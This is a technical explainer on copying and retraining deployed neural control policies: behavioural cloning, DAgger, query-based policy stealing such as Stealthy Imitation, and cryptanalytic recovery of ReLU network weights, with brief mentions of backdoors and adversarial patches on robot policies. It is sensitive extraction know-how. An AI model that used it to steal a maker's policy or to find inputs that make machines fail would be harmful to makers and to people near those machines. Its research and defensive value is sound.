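# Retraining a learned control policy without its original code or training pipeline

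## What is in a deployed control policy, and what stays with its maker?

A learned control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions for a robot, vehicle, drone or industrial plant. Its maker trains it, usually in simulation, and installs it in a product. The maker normally keeps the training pipeline, which consists of the data, simulator, training code and tests used to produce the network. People without this pipeline may still want to change how the policy behaves, or want another network that does the same job. How much they can do depends first on what the product contains and how much of it they can access.

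These networks are often small because they have to be fast. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites learned policies for robotic arms, drones and the magnetic control of fusion plasma, where a controller has at most 100 microseconds for each decision.

### The control loop

A control policy works in a loop. Sensors and software assemble an observation, which is a list of numbers. The policy maps it to an action, another list of numbers, which the motors carry out. The action changes the environment (the machine and its surroundings), and the next observation reflects that change. Unlike an image classifier, a control policy therefore helps determine its own future inputs, so small errors can compound.

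In a larger robot, the policy is one of several stages. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots built around large pretrained models, separates perception, planning, policy, motion control and execution. Someone who only sees the robot move is observing execution, the last of these stages.

The running example is a simulated one-legged robot. *Hopper*, a page in the manual for Gymnasium, a free library of test environments, lists 11 observations: the height of the torso, four angles, two linear speeds and four angular velocities. Each action sets three torques between −1 and 1, one each for the thigh, leg and foot joints. The policy chooses an action every 0.008 seconds, or 125 times a second.

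Between the 11 inputs and the 3 outputs, suppose two hidden layers of 256 units. Stable Baselines3's *Policy Networks*, part of the manual for a widely used training library, gives this as the default size for soft actor-critic, a standard training algorithm. Written out, the policy is three lines of arithmetic:

- h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
- a = tanh(W₃h₂ + b₃)

Here x is the observation and a is the action. The W's are tables of weights, and the b's are lists of constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh squeezes each output to between −1 and 1.

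### Reward and demonstration

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise its expected return. Each step produces a numerical reward, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the return as the sum of future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The hopper's reward at each step is a fixed bonus for staying upright, plus a term for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques (by default 0.001 times the sum of their squares).

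Most methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate how much future reward to expect. The robot doesn't need to run the critic, so the maker can give it inputs that are available only in simulation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives contact forces, exact velocities and terrain geometry as examples of this "privileged information".

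Imitation learning starts from recorded behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes two forms. Behavioural cloning is supervised training on recorded pairs of observation and action. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that would explain the recordings, then looks for a policy that maximises it. An outside party has no access to the maker's reward, but may be able to use either method by recording the maker's policy at work and treating it as the expert to imitate. Policy stealing is based on this approach.

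### What ships

A dancing robot shows where the line falls. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 powered joints, to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance taken from a single video. The pipeline included:

- the reference motion, extracted from the video and fitted to the robot's skeleton
- a physics simulator running 2,048 copies of the robot at once
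- rewards for following the reference, with penalties for abrupt actions, unwanted contacts and joints close to their limits
- random variation in floor friction, link masses, motor gains and other physical properties, so that the policy would cope with a real robot
- a critic with 286 inputs
- trials of eleven successive versions, each on the real machine

One file went onto the robot. It contained the policy network (160 inputs, three hidden layers and 29 outputs, about 250,000 parameters) and 11 configuration entries, including each joint's stiffness and damping, the starting pose and the length of the motion. None of the entries Shehata names concerns the reward or the simulator.

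The tests also stay with the maker. Shehata's third version ended training with a lower reward than the second (35.4 against 40.3) but worked better on the robot, because Shehata had trained it to rely less on a drifting position estimate. Someone with only the two policy files would have to run both on a robot to find out which was better, and still wouldn't know why.

The weights make a working controller only when combined with the right configuration entries. The export software once wrote the entries incorrectly, and the robot trembled, veered and fell, although the network was correct and the file loaded without an error. The dance policy also needs much softer joints than the walking controller on the same robot, so the runtime software changes the motor gains at every switch between the two.

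Practice varies on where those settings live:

- *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid policy with 139 inputs and 26 outputs whose input scaling sits inside the network file. One unit of action means between 0.15 and 0.825 radians, depending on the joint.
- *AGILE* (2026) pairs the network with a separate readable file of joint names, observation order, history buffers and action scaling, and *ZEST* (2026) stores metadata that configures the controller automatically.
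- The exported file in *PredActor* (2026) also holds a noise schedule, because its network is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps.
- RAI Institute's *Exporter Tutorial* goes furthest, putting all the observation and action processing into one network file.
- Stable Baselines3's *Exporting models* is near the other end. Its standard export leaves out the final rescaling of actions, and in one example the input statistics travel in a file of their own.

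All of these come from research groups or developers of open tools who want other people to be able to run the policy. A manufacturer has to put the same information on the machine, including input scaling and action limits, because the policy cannot work without it. But the manufacturer has no reason to label that information, which may be stored in compiled code with no names to identify it.

A deployed policy normally ships without the reward, simulator, training data, critic, test records or optimiser state (the running statistics that a training algorithm keeps so that it can resume where it stopped). A leaked training checkpoint would contain much more than an exported policy. In Stable Baselines3, for example, the "policy" during training includes the policy network, critic and optimisers.

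### What export does to the network

Export removes whatever the machine does not need at run time, including the critic. Many algorithms add randomness to actions during training so that the policy explores, and the deployed version drops it. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which training samples each action from a bell curve and the deployed policy outputs the middle of the curve. In soft actor-critic, a separate branch of the network computes the width of the curve, and Kresse and Lampert discard that branch after training.

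Next, deployment software merges layers. Some networks contain a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each unit's output using statistics gathered in training. At run time this layer only multiplies by a constant c and adds a constant d, so the exporter can absorb both into the previous layer. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives the formulas, in which a weight w becomes c·w and a bias b becomes c·b + d. The output does not change, but the file now holds only the product c·w, and the original c and w cannot be recovered from that alone because many pairs give the same product. ONNX Runtime, a common program for running exported networks, makes similar simplifications by default, computing constant parts in advance and deleting leftovers from training.

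Quantisation, unlike merging, loses information. It stores each weight at low precision so that the network fits on a small chip. With 3 bits, a weight can take only eight values, each a fixed step multiplied by an integer from −4 to 3. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.8, Kresse and Lampert's scheme makes the step 0.2, so a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.4 and the original value can't be recovered from the file.

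Across five simulated robots, Kresse and Lampert matched full-precision policies using only 2 or 3 bits per weight, counting as a match any average score within one standard deviation of the original's. On the hopper, they could also cut each of the two hidden layers from 256 units to 16, leaving 515 parameters. However, they trained these networks with the rounding already in place, which usually works better than rounding a finished network, and they tested them only in simulation. Still, very different sets of weights can evidently do the same job about equally well, so one can infer little from a good score about which weights produced it.

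### 69,635 numbers without labels

The full-size hopper policy has this many parameters:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 11 × 256 | 256 | 3,072 |
| First to second hidden layer | 256 × 256 | 256 | 65,792 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 256 × 3 | 3 | 771 |
| Whole policy | | | 69,635 |

An outside party with only the policy's 69,635 parameters has no record of what each input measures. Input 7, for example, appears in the network only as a column of 256 weights. Gymnasium numbers the observations from 0, so input 7 is the torso's angular velocity in radians per second. If the numbering started from 1, input 7 would be the torso's vertical speed in metres per second, and the 256 weights would be the same.

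The unit can't be read from the weights either. If the angular velocity arrived in degrees per second instead of radians per second, every reading would be about 57.3 times larger, but dividing the 256 weights by 57.3 would leave every product, and therefore every torque, unchanged. Makers also commonly subtract an average μ from each input and divide by a spread σ before the network sees it. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) gives the algebra for folding this step into the first layer. Each weight w becomes w/σ, and the bias falls by the sum of all the wμ/σ terms. The network then accepts raw readings, and μ and σ no longer appear as separate numbers.

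In practice the outside party usually has more than the numbers. The software that calls the network has to connect some sensor to input 7, and a person with the machine on a bench can tilt it and see what changes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, a study of copying image classifiers, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) expected unknown inputs to be harder to work out than unknown outputs, though their preliminary tests suggested that neither was a serious obstacle. Unknown inputs are probably a bigger problem for a control policy. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a standard for testing robot policies, fixes image colour order and layout because a policy trained under one convention and run under another can fail silently.

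### Levels of access and aims

Gong and colleagues sort access to a robot's components into none, black-box, grey-box and white-box. For a control policy it helps to be more concrete:

- **Watching.** The outside party sees the machine behave but does not choose its situation, and often sees only the movement, without the observation or the action behind it.
- **Querying.** The outside party chooses inputs and sees the policy's outputs. On a physical machine this can be slow, since many observations arise only when the machine is actually in that state.
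- **Holding the executable.** The outside party has the program that runs the policy, even if its contents are unreadable, and can query it without the machine. A real hopper would produce 125 pairs of observation and action a second, each closely resembling the last. Kresse and Lampert estimate that their shrunken hopper policy, on a low-end chip, could produce 4.8 million a second.
- **Holding the weights.** The outside party can read the numbers and the architecture, and so can compute how each weight affects the output.

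An outside party may also have any of three aims. The first is a functional copy, a new network that behaves much like the original on the inputs that matter. The second, equivalent extraction, is stricter, because the new network must give the same output as the original on every input, or almost every input. It does not require identical weights, because outputs can never determine them. Jagielski and colleagues point out that multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number does not change the network's output. They achieved equivalent extraction by queries alone for networks with one hidden layer and very precise outputs, whereas the hopper policy has two hidden layers. The third aim is to make the machine do something else, and an outside party with this aim may not want a copy at all.

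| Aim | Least access that can be enough | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional copy | Watching, if the records include observations and actions | Querying lets the outside party choose which situations to record |
| Equivalent extraction | Querying, for some small networks with precise outputs | Holding the weights settles the matter at once |
| Changed behaviour | Querying, plus control over what reaches the motors | Holding the weights allows fine-tuning, which is further training from the existing numbers |

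The people involved differ in what they have, what they want, and their legal position. The owner of an abandoned product has the device, probably no documents, and a practical problem, such as a replacement motor that behaves differently from the old one. An accident investigator needs to know what the policy would have done in a particular state. Researchers want to check a maker's safety claims or study how such networks work. A rival wants the performance without paying for the training, and a hostile party may want to find inputs that make the machine fail.

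Jagielski and colleagues consider only the last two, which they call theft and reconnaissance, and observe that the two require different copies. A thief needs a copy that does the task well, even if it avoids the original's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs a copy that reproduces those mistakes, because an attack that works on the copy has to work on the original. The investigator also needs the mistakes reproduced, since a copy without the fault can't be used to explain the accident.

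## Can a policy be copied by watching or querying it?

An outside party can copy a control policy by collecting examples of what it does and training a new network to do the same, without opening the policy's file. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, uses the term "model extraction" for cloning a deployed model through repeated queries. The quality of the copy depends heavily on which situations the examples cover.

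### Behavioural cloning as copying

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. On the hopper, each recorded example pairs an observation of 11 readings with the 3 torques that the original policy produced for it. Suppose that for one observation the original outputs torques of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7, and the copy outputs 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. The squared error is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. Training adjusts the copy's weights to minimise the average of this error over all the recorded examples. The procedure doesn't require the maker's reward, training algorithm or architecture.

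A copy can have a low average error on the recordings and still perform badly, because its actions affect its later inputs. If the copy tips the hopper slightly too far forward, the next reading comes from a posture that isn't in the recordings, so the copy's next action is likely to be worse.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the original, measured in the states that the original visits. Then:

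cost of the copy ≤ cost of the original + T²ε

Roughly, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the copy may be in states that the recordings never covered, where it could incur the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining steps, for a total of at most T. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the resulting loss is at most 100, so the expected extra loss is at most 10.

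This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each mistake feeds into the next input. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With the same T and ε, this comes to about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later inputs.

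On the hopper, 100 steps last only 0.8 seconds. Over 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, the same ε gives a bound of 1,000, which is already the most any policy can lose, so the bound provides no guarantee.

The remedy is to collect examples in the states that the copy itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell call their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the original at work and train a first copy on the recordings.
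2. Run the copy and save the states it gets into.
3. Obtain the original's action for each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

If ε is now the error rate in the states the copy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 × u. This is far below the earlier bound of 10 when the original can recover from any wrong action within a few steps, because u is then a small constant. But if one wrong action can make the machine fall with no way to recover, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

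Step 3 needs a teacher that can answer for any state, even an unusual one. Ross and colleagues used a human player for a racing game and a planning program for *Super Mario Bros.* With query access, the deployed policy can be the teacher. It is probably better than a person because it returns an exact action for any observation and doesn't get tired. Step 2 also needs the machine, or a simulator of it, to run the copy. If the owner uses the real machine, early copies will sometimes make it fall over.

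*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) shows the procedure on a robot that plays air hockey. The researchers recorded 20,000 complete episodes (713,257 steps) of a finished policy and trained smaller networks to match its actions. Then, in a single further round, they let each kind of small network play, had the original policy relabel every valid step, and trained again. The researchers owned the original, but the smaller networks learned only from its actions and never from its internal state, so an outside party with query access and a simulator could do the same.

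### Copying continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts mistakes, which makes sense when the action is a choice between buttons, but a torque is continuous. If the original outputs 0.41 and the copy outputs 0.42, that counts as a mistake, so ε is close to 1 for any copy and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this point formally in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They also prove that, for some machines and policies, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the machine on its own tends to settle down after a disturbance. An error that grew by 5% a step, for example, would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps.

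The proof uses two machines, each with a policy that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to tell which machine they came from. A copy of either policy is therefore wrong for one of the machines, where small errors then compound. The result applies to any training method that uses recordings alone. If the machine is unstable without constant correction, as a one-legged robot is, a more sophisticated kind of copy doesn't help either.

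These are worst-case results, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe ways to avoid them. Plain cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Copies that are not both smooth and deterministic can also do better, and in their experiments a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain cloning.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices prevent the copy's errors from growing exponentially. With action chunking, the copy outputs several actions at once and carries them all out before it takes a new sensor reading. This is enough for machines that are stable on their own. For other machines, whoever records the data has to add random noise to the original's actions, so that the data include small departures from the path and the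 original's corrections. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, enough noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the original. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than added noise.

An outside party who only watches the machine gets poor data when the original policy works well, because the machine rarely makes errors and so rarely shows how it recovers from them. Someone who can query the policy, or disturb the machine while it runs, can get those missing examples.

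### The first stolen policies

Early research on stealing reinforcement-learning policies used simple games and gave the attacker a lot of help. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used CartPole, where a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained three target policies with different algorithms and recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each. The attacker watched without interfering, but saw the reward at every step and could practise in a replica of the environment.

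Behzadan and Hsu wanted the copies for reconnaissance, and stopped training before the copies had learned to balance the pole optimally. They measured whether a small change to the input that altered the copy's action would also alter the original's. This happened between 156 and 175 times in a 500-step episode for copies made from 5,000 recorded steps, and between 3 and 75 times, depending on the target, for copies made from 1,000. More recordings evidently made the copies more faithful. But Behzadan and Hsu give no figure for changes designed on an unrelated CartPole policy, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from copying.

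Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, went further and tried to match both the original policy's score and its behaviour. Their attacker can run the original in its normal environment, observe the states and actions, and compare its score with the copy's, but does not know its weights, architecture, training algorithm or action probabilities. The attack has two stages.

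In the first stage, the attacker works out which algorithm trained the original policy. Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 sequences of actions from each policy, and trained a classifier on the resulting 12,500 sequences. On CartPole, the classifier identified the right algorithm 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was more accurate on the video game *Pong*.

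The second stage, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a discriminator network to tell the original's behaviour from the copy's, and trains the copy to make that harder. On CartPole, copies trained with the same algorithm as the original often reached its score, sometimes after several attempts, but copies trained with a different algorithm rarely did. For one of the algorithms, Chen and colleagues found that the action probabilities of the original and the copy differed by less than 0.05 in 97% of states, on a standard measure where 0 is a perfect match. A policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm did not match the original this closely, so the copy had learned something specific to the original.

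Both studies are limited as evidence about real machines because the attacker has access to the environment. Someone who can run CartPole at will can train a CartPole policy, and Chen and colleagues say that the imitation stage takes about as many resources as training a new model. A rival who only wants the performance would therefore gain little from copying, though the copy still matters to an attacker or investigator who needs the original's particular behaviour. Both studies also tested policies that choose from a short list of actions, two for CartPole and six for *Pong*, rather than policies that output continuous torques.

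### Copying without the machine or its input ranges

*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) studies an attacker who has no access to the policy's environment. The attacker can send numbers to the policy, perhaps over a network, and read the actions it returns, but has no machine, simulator or reward. The attacker also does not know the policy's architecture, what each input means or what range of values it takes.

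The missing ranges are the main difficulty. A thief who copies an image classifier knows that pixel values run from 0 to 255. For the hopper, one input might stay within a few tenths of its average while another swings by several units, and queries in the wrong region teach the copy nothing useful. Zhuang and colleagues therefore try to find the states that the original normally visits, and copy its behaviour there. They describe those states with a mean μ and a spread σ for each input, and start by guessing μ = 0 and σ = 1 for all of them. Then the attack repeats four steps:

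1. **Query.** Draw at least 100,000 random states from the current guess, send them to the original and record its actions.
2. **Clone.** Train a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
3. **Train a discriminator.** This second network receives a state and an action and estimates whether the action came from the original or the copy.
4. **Refine the guess.** Give each state a weight r, which is large where the discriminator easily recognises the original's action, meaning that the copy imitates it badly. The weighted averages become the next guess.

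For each input, with s as its value in a queried state, the last step is:

- new μ = Σ(r·s) / Σr
- new σ² = Σ(r·(s − new μ)²) / Σr

Suppose one input took the values 0, 1 and 2 in three queries, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The new mean is (0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. With equal weights it would have been 1, so the guess has moved towards 2, the value where the copy did worst.

States where a policy is hard to copy are worth looking for, because they are probably in the region where it was trained. Zhuang and colleagues reason that training gives a policy complicated responses in the states it visits and leaves it with simple ones elsewhere. Far outside the hopper policy's normal range, for example, its final tanh tends to be stuck near −1 or 1, and a copy learns the constant output almost immediately.

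They tested this on 600 deliberately wrong guesses for each of three simulated robots, training a copy on each guess and measuring its error. The closer a guess was to the true distribution of states, the larger the copy's error tended to be. The rank correlation between the copy's error and the guess's distance from the true distribution was −0.84 on the hopper, −0.78 on a two-legged walker and −0.81 on HalfCheetah, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, every guess used the correct spreads and only shifted the means, so the test doesn't show how reliable the signal is when the spreads are wrong too, as they are at the start of a real attack.

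In every round, the attack also trains a fresh network on a fixed number of pairs and records its error. When the refinement budget runs out, the attacker returns to the guess with the highest error, uses about a million reserved queries on it, and trains the final copy from scratch.

Zhuang and colleagues compared this with a method from image classification, in which a generator network produces inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. That method failed because, when inputs can take any value, the two disagree at an unlimited number of points, and the generator can keep finding such points without moving towards realistic inputs.

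A maker can defeat the attack with fairly little effort by answering out-of-range queries with random actions, at least where the maker controls how queries reach the policy.

Stealthy Imitation uses millions of queries to estimate statistics close to the averages and spreads that makers use to scale a policy's inputs. Zhuang and colleagues found that sampling inputs using the true averages and spreads was enough for successful cloning, even though real inputs are correlated and don't follow bell curves. An outside party who has the file of input statistics could probably skip the estimation.

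### Results and query budgets

The hopper policy in these experiments was much like the running example. After 5 million queries, the copy achieved 97% of the original's return in the main experiment and an average of 98% over five runs. A copy made from the same number of random queries with a fixed spread of 10 reached 70%, but this soon fell below 25% with more queries.

The table gives averages over five runs. The times assume an interface that accepts 50 queries a second.

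| Simulated task | Inputs | Queries | Time at 50 per second | Share of the original's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 5 million | 28 hours | 98% |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 5 million | 28 hours | 36% |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 10 million | 56 hours | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5 million | 28 hours | 40% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 50 million | 11.6 days | 64% |
| Panda arm, reaching | 12 | 10 million | 56 hours | 100% |
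| Panda arm, pick and place | 25 | 10 million | 56 hours | 70% |
| Panda arm, sliding | 24 | 50 million | 11.6 days | 21% |

HalfCheetah had the weakest result of the first three robots. Its five runs varied a lot, and the main experiment reached only 47% after 50 million queries. The most likely reason is that its starting guess was about seven times further from the truth than the hopper's, on the measure Zhuang and colleagues use. After 50 million queries, the HalfCheetah guess was still worse than the hopper's starting guess.

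Zhuang and colleagues downloaded target policies that independent contributors had trained and published for a simulated Panda, a commercial robot arm. The default guess about the input ranges happened to be nearly right for these tasks, which would have made the test too easy, so they started from the true spreads and shifted every mean by three spreads. The arm results therefore come from an attacker who already knew something about the input ranges.

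The sliding task shows a limit that more queries may not remove. The arm has to strike an object so that it slides to a target, and after the strike the policy mostly waits. The attack found the right region of states, cutting the distance between its guess and the true distribution by 77%, but the policy is waiting in most of those states, so the copy learned to wait. On the task's scale from −50 to 0, the original averaged −12, and a copy 21% as good would score about −42. The same thing could happen with any policy whose important actions are brief and rare, such as an emergency stop, and the copy's average error might still be very low.

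Behavioural cloning also leaves the copy's return sensitive to architectural details that shouldn't matter much. When Zhuang and colleagues gave the copy more layers or fewer units than the original, the attack usually found a similar region, but the copy's return varied more. They attribute this variation to compounding errors.

Whether 28 hours is realistic depends on the interface. The attack sends made-up combinations of heights, angles and speeds, and a physical hopper can't be put into most of them on demand, so the outside party has to feed numbers directly to the policy through a network connection, a test port or the executable. With the executable, 5 million queries would take about a second at the 4.8 million actions a second that Kresse and Lampert estimated for their shrunken hopper policy. The computing for the hopper attack finished within 2 hours on one graphics card, compared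 with about 12 hours to train the original policy.

An outside party with a simulator can copy the policy with fewer queries. The air hockey recordings would take about four hours at 50 steps a second, not counting the extra round.

### Larger robot policies

All the policies stolen so far are small, and Stealthy Imitation leaves out policies that take camera images. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. Little has been published on stealing them. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, collected 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 target image classifiers, and the review mentions autonomous driving only as one of the other fields these attacks have reached.

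Security research on large robot policies has concentrated on making them fail. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) lists manipulated instructions, altered images and backdoors as the attacks studied on robots that follow instructions, but does not list copying. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers an attacker who can submit images and instructions to a vision-language-action model and read the predicted actions. A thief would need the same access to copy the policy, but the attacker in this paper uses it to design a printed patch that misleads the robot.

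*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) gives reasons to expect that copying would be hard. Makers often train these models on huge, varied collections of private data, sometimes from many kinds of robot. A thief with one robot, or with paid access that limits the number of queries, might not be able to collect enough examples at a sensible price. The copy would also tend to perform worse than the original. The paper argues these points without measuring them, and its researchers were defending a watermark that copying might remove. The argument still seems right for a thief who wants everything the model can do. Copying one narrow skill, such as folding a particular box, should take far fewer examples, but how many is unknown.

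The obstacles also differ from those in Stealthy Imitation. The range of pixel values is already known, so a thief wouldn't have to search for input ranges. But random pixels don't resemble camera images of a kitchen, and the thief would need realistic images that change realistically as the robot moves. A similar robot in a similar room or a good simulator could supply them, which means the thief would again need an environment.

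### What a copy lacks as a starting point for retraining

A functional copy gives the outside party a network whose weights it can read and fine-tune. The outside party also chose the architecture, so it has no file format to decipher. That may be enough for someone who wants to change what the machine does, but a copy is in several ways a worse starting point than the original training run.

Queries reach only the policy network, so an outsider who wants to continue with reinforcement learning has to train a new critic and write a new reward. The deployed policy also returns a single action for each state, so the copy doesn't record how widely the original explored around that action during training.

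The copy is also least reliable in the situations that retraining is likely to put it in. Fine-tuning the hopper to move faster, for example, will push it into speeds and postures that the original rarely visited, where the copy's behaviour depends mostly on chance details of its own training. The original may also have learned to cope with slippery floors or a weak motor because its simulator included them. If the recordings contain no slippery floors, the copy may not be able to handle them, and a test on a dry floor won't show this.

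Hidden behaviour can disappear in the same way. Chen and colleagues copied CartPole policies in which the maker had planted unusual responses to unusual states as proof of ownership. The copies scored as well as the originals in normal play but didn't reproduce the planted responses. This loss would help a thief, but it also means that a copy could badly mislead an investigator looking for a rare fault.

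## Can the exact weights be computed from a policy's outputs?

For some networks, the weights can be computed exactly, apart from a few differences that never affect the output. This is equivalent extraction, so the copy should keep most of the rare faults that behavioural cloning misses. The methods come from cryptography. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares the task to finding a cipher's secret key by encrypting chosen messages. Neural networks aren't designed to resist this kind of attack, unlike modern ciphers, which took cryptographers decades to develop.

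The attack works only if the outside party can send any input, sees the full numerical output at 64-bit precision, and knows the architecture. Every hidden unit (neuron) must also be a ReLU.

### Bends in the output

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A ReLU network only scales, adds and nests ReLUs, so its output is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight pieces. The slope changes only where the input to some ReLU crosses zero. A network input where this happens is called a critical point.

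Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 6) − ReLU(x + 1)

The first unit switches on at x = 2, where 3x − 6 is zero, and the second at x = −1. This gives three straight pieces:

- below −1, both units are off and the slope is 0
- between −1 and 2, only the second unit is on and the slope is −1
- above 2, both units are on and the slope is 6 − 1 = 5

The slope therefore changes by −1 at x = −1 and by 6 at x = 2. Someone who sees only the outputs can measure these changes with a second difference, where ε is a small step:

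[f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)] / ε

Adding the policy's outputs at x − ε and x + ε, subtracting twice its output at x, and dividing by ε gives zero on a straight piece and the change in slope at a bend. At x = 2 with ε = 0.1, the outputs on either side are −2.5 and −2.9 and the output at x is −3, so the slope changes by (−2.5 − 2.9 + 6)/0.1 = 6.

Finding a bend takes a few queries. The outside party measures the output and slope at two points, extends both lines until they cross, and queries the network there. The line from x = 0 is −1 − x, and the line from x = 4 is 5x − 13. They cross at x = 2 with a predicted output of −3, and the network returns −3. If the prediction fails, there is more than one bend between the two points, and the search continues in each half.

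This check can accept a point where there is no bend. With starting points −3 and 4, the lines cross at x = 2.6, and the prediction of 0 is correct there even though the slope doesn't change. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) adds a test that the slopes on the two sides differ. The slope is 5 on both sides of 2.6, so the test rejects that point.

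### What the outputs leave open

The bend at x = 2 gives the product 2 × 3 = 6, but not the separate weights 2 and 3. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that weights can be rescaled in this way without changing the function. For example, 2·ReLU(3x − 6), 6·ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(6x − 12) are the same function. The order of the units is also arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their weights changes nothing. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that an extracted network can merge duplicate units and drop units that the next layer multiplies by zero. These differences don't matter for running the policy, but different scaling can change how it behaves in later fine-tuning.

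The sign of a unit does matter. For example, 6·ReLU(x − 2) and 6·ReLU(2 − x) both bend at x = 2 with a slope change of 6, so measuring the bend doesn't show whether the unit is on to the right of 2 or to the left. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any number z, the two functions differ by the straight line 6x − 12. No other part of the network can make up that difference, so only one sign gives the right network.

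With two units, one can try every combination of signs. If only the first unit had the opposite sign, the slope below −1 would be −6. If only the second did, the slope would be 1, and if both did, it would be −5. The measured slope is 0, so neither sign needs changing. But each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

### One layer at a time

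When a network has several inputs, the outside party takes a second difference along each one. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and −6 on two inputs, and the next layer multiplies its output by 2. At a critical point of this unit, the second differences are 2·|3| = 6 and 2·|−6| = 12. Moving both inputs together gives 2·|3 − 6| = 6, not the 18 that weights of the same sign would give, so the weights must have opposite signs. This gives the ratio 1 : −2, which is the unit's signature: its list of weights up to an unknown multiplier that may be negative. The bias follows because the unit's input is zero at the critical point.

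Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, give the general formula for a unit in any layer:

second difference along Δ = g·|a·FΔ|

Here Δ is the direction of the step, F is the combined effect of the earlier layers near that point, a is the unit's list of weights, and g is the combined effect of everything after the unit. For the first layer, F drops out.

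The attack of Carlini and colleagues in 2020 uses these measurements as follows:

1. **Find critical points** by searching along random lines. At this stage nobody knows which unit, or even which layer, each point belongs to.
2. **Compute signatures** as if every point belonged to the first layer. Points from the same first-layer unit give the same signature again and again. Points from deeper units give answers that don't match one another, and the attack discards them.
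3. **Settle the sign** of each unit.
4. **Peel off the layer.** Once the first layer is known, the outside party can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer.
5. **Repeat** until only the output layer is left. It has no ReLU, so ordinary linear equations are enough.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. On average, half of the units in the previous layer output zero at any given point, so a critical point gives no information about the weights attached to those units. The attack therefore combines partial signatures that agree where they overlap. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. To avoid this, Carlini and colleagues refined each layer before going on to the next. They predicted where its critical points should be, found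 where they actually were, and solved for the weights again.

These are some of the networks they extracted, all with a single output. The last column assumes 50 queries a second, as in the policy-stealing results above.

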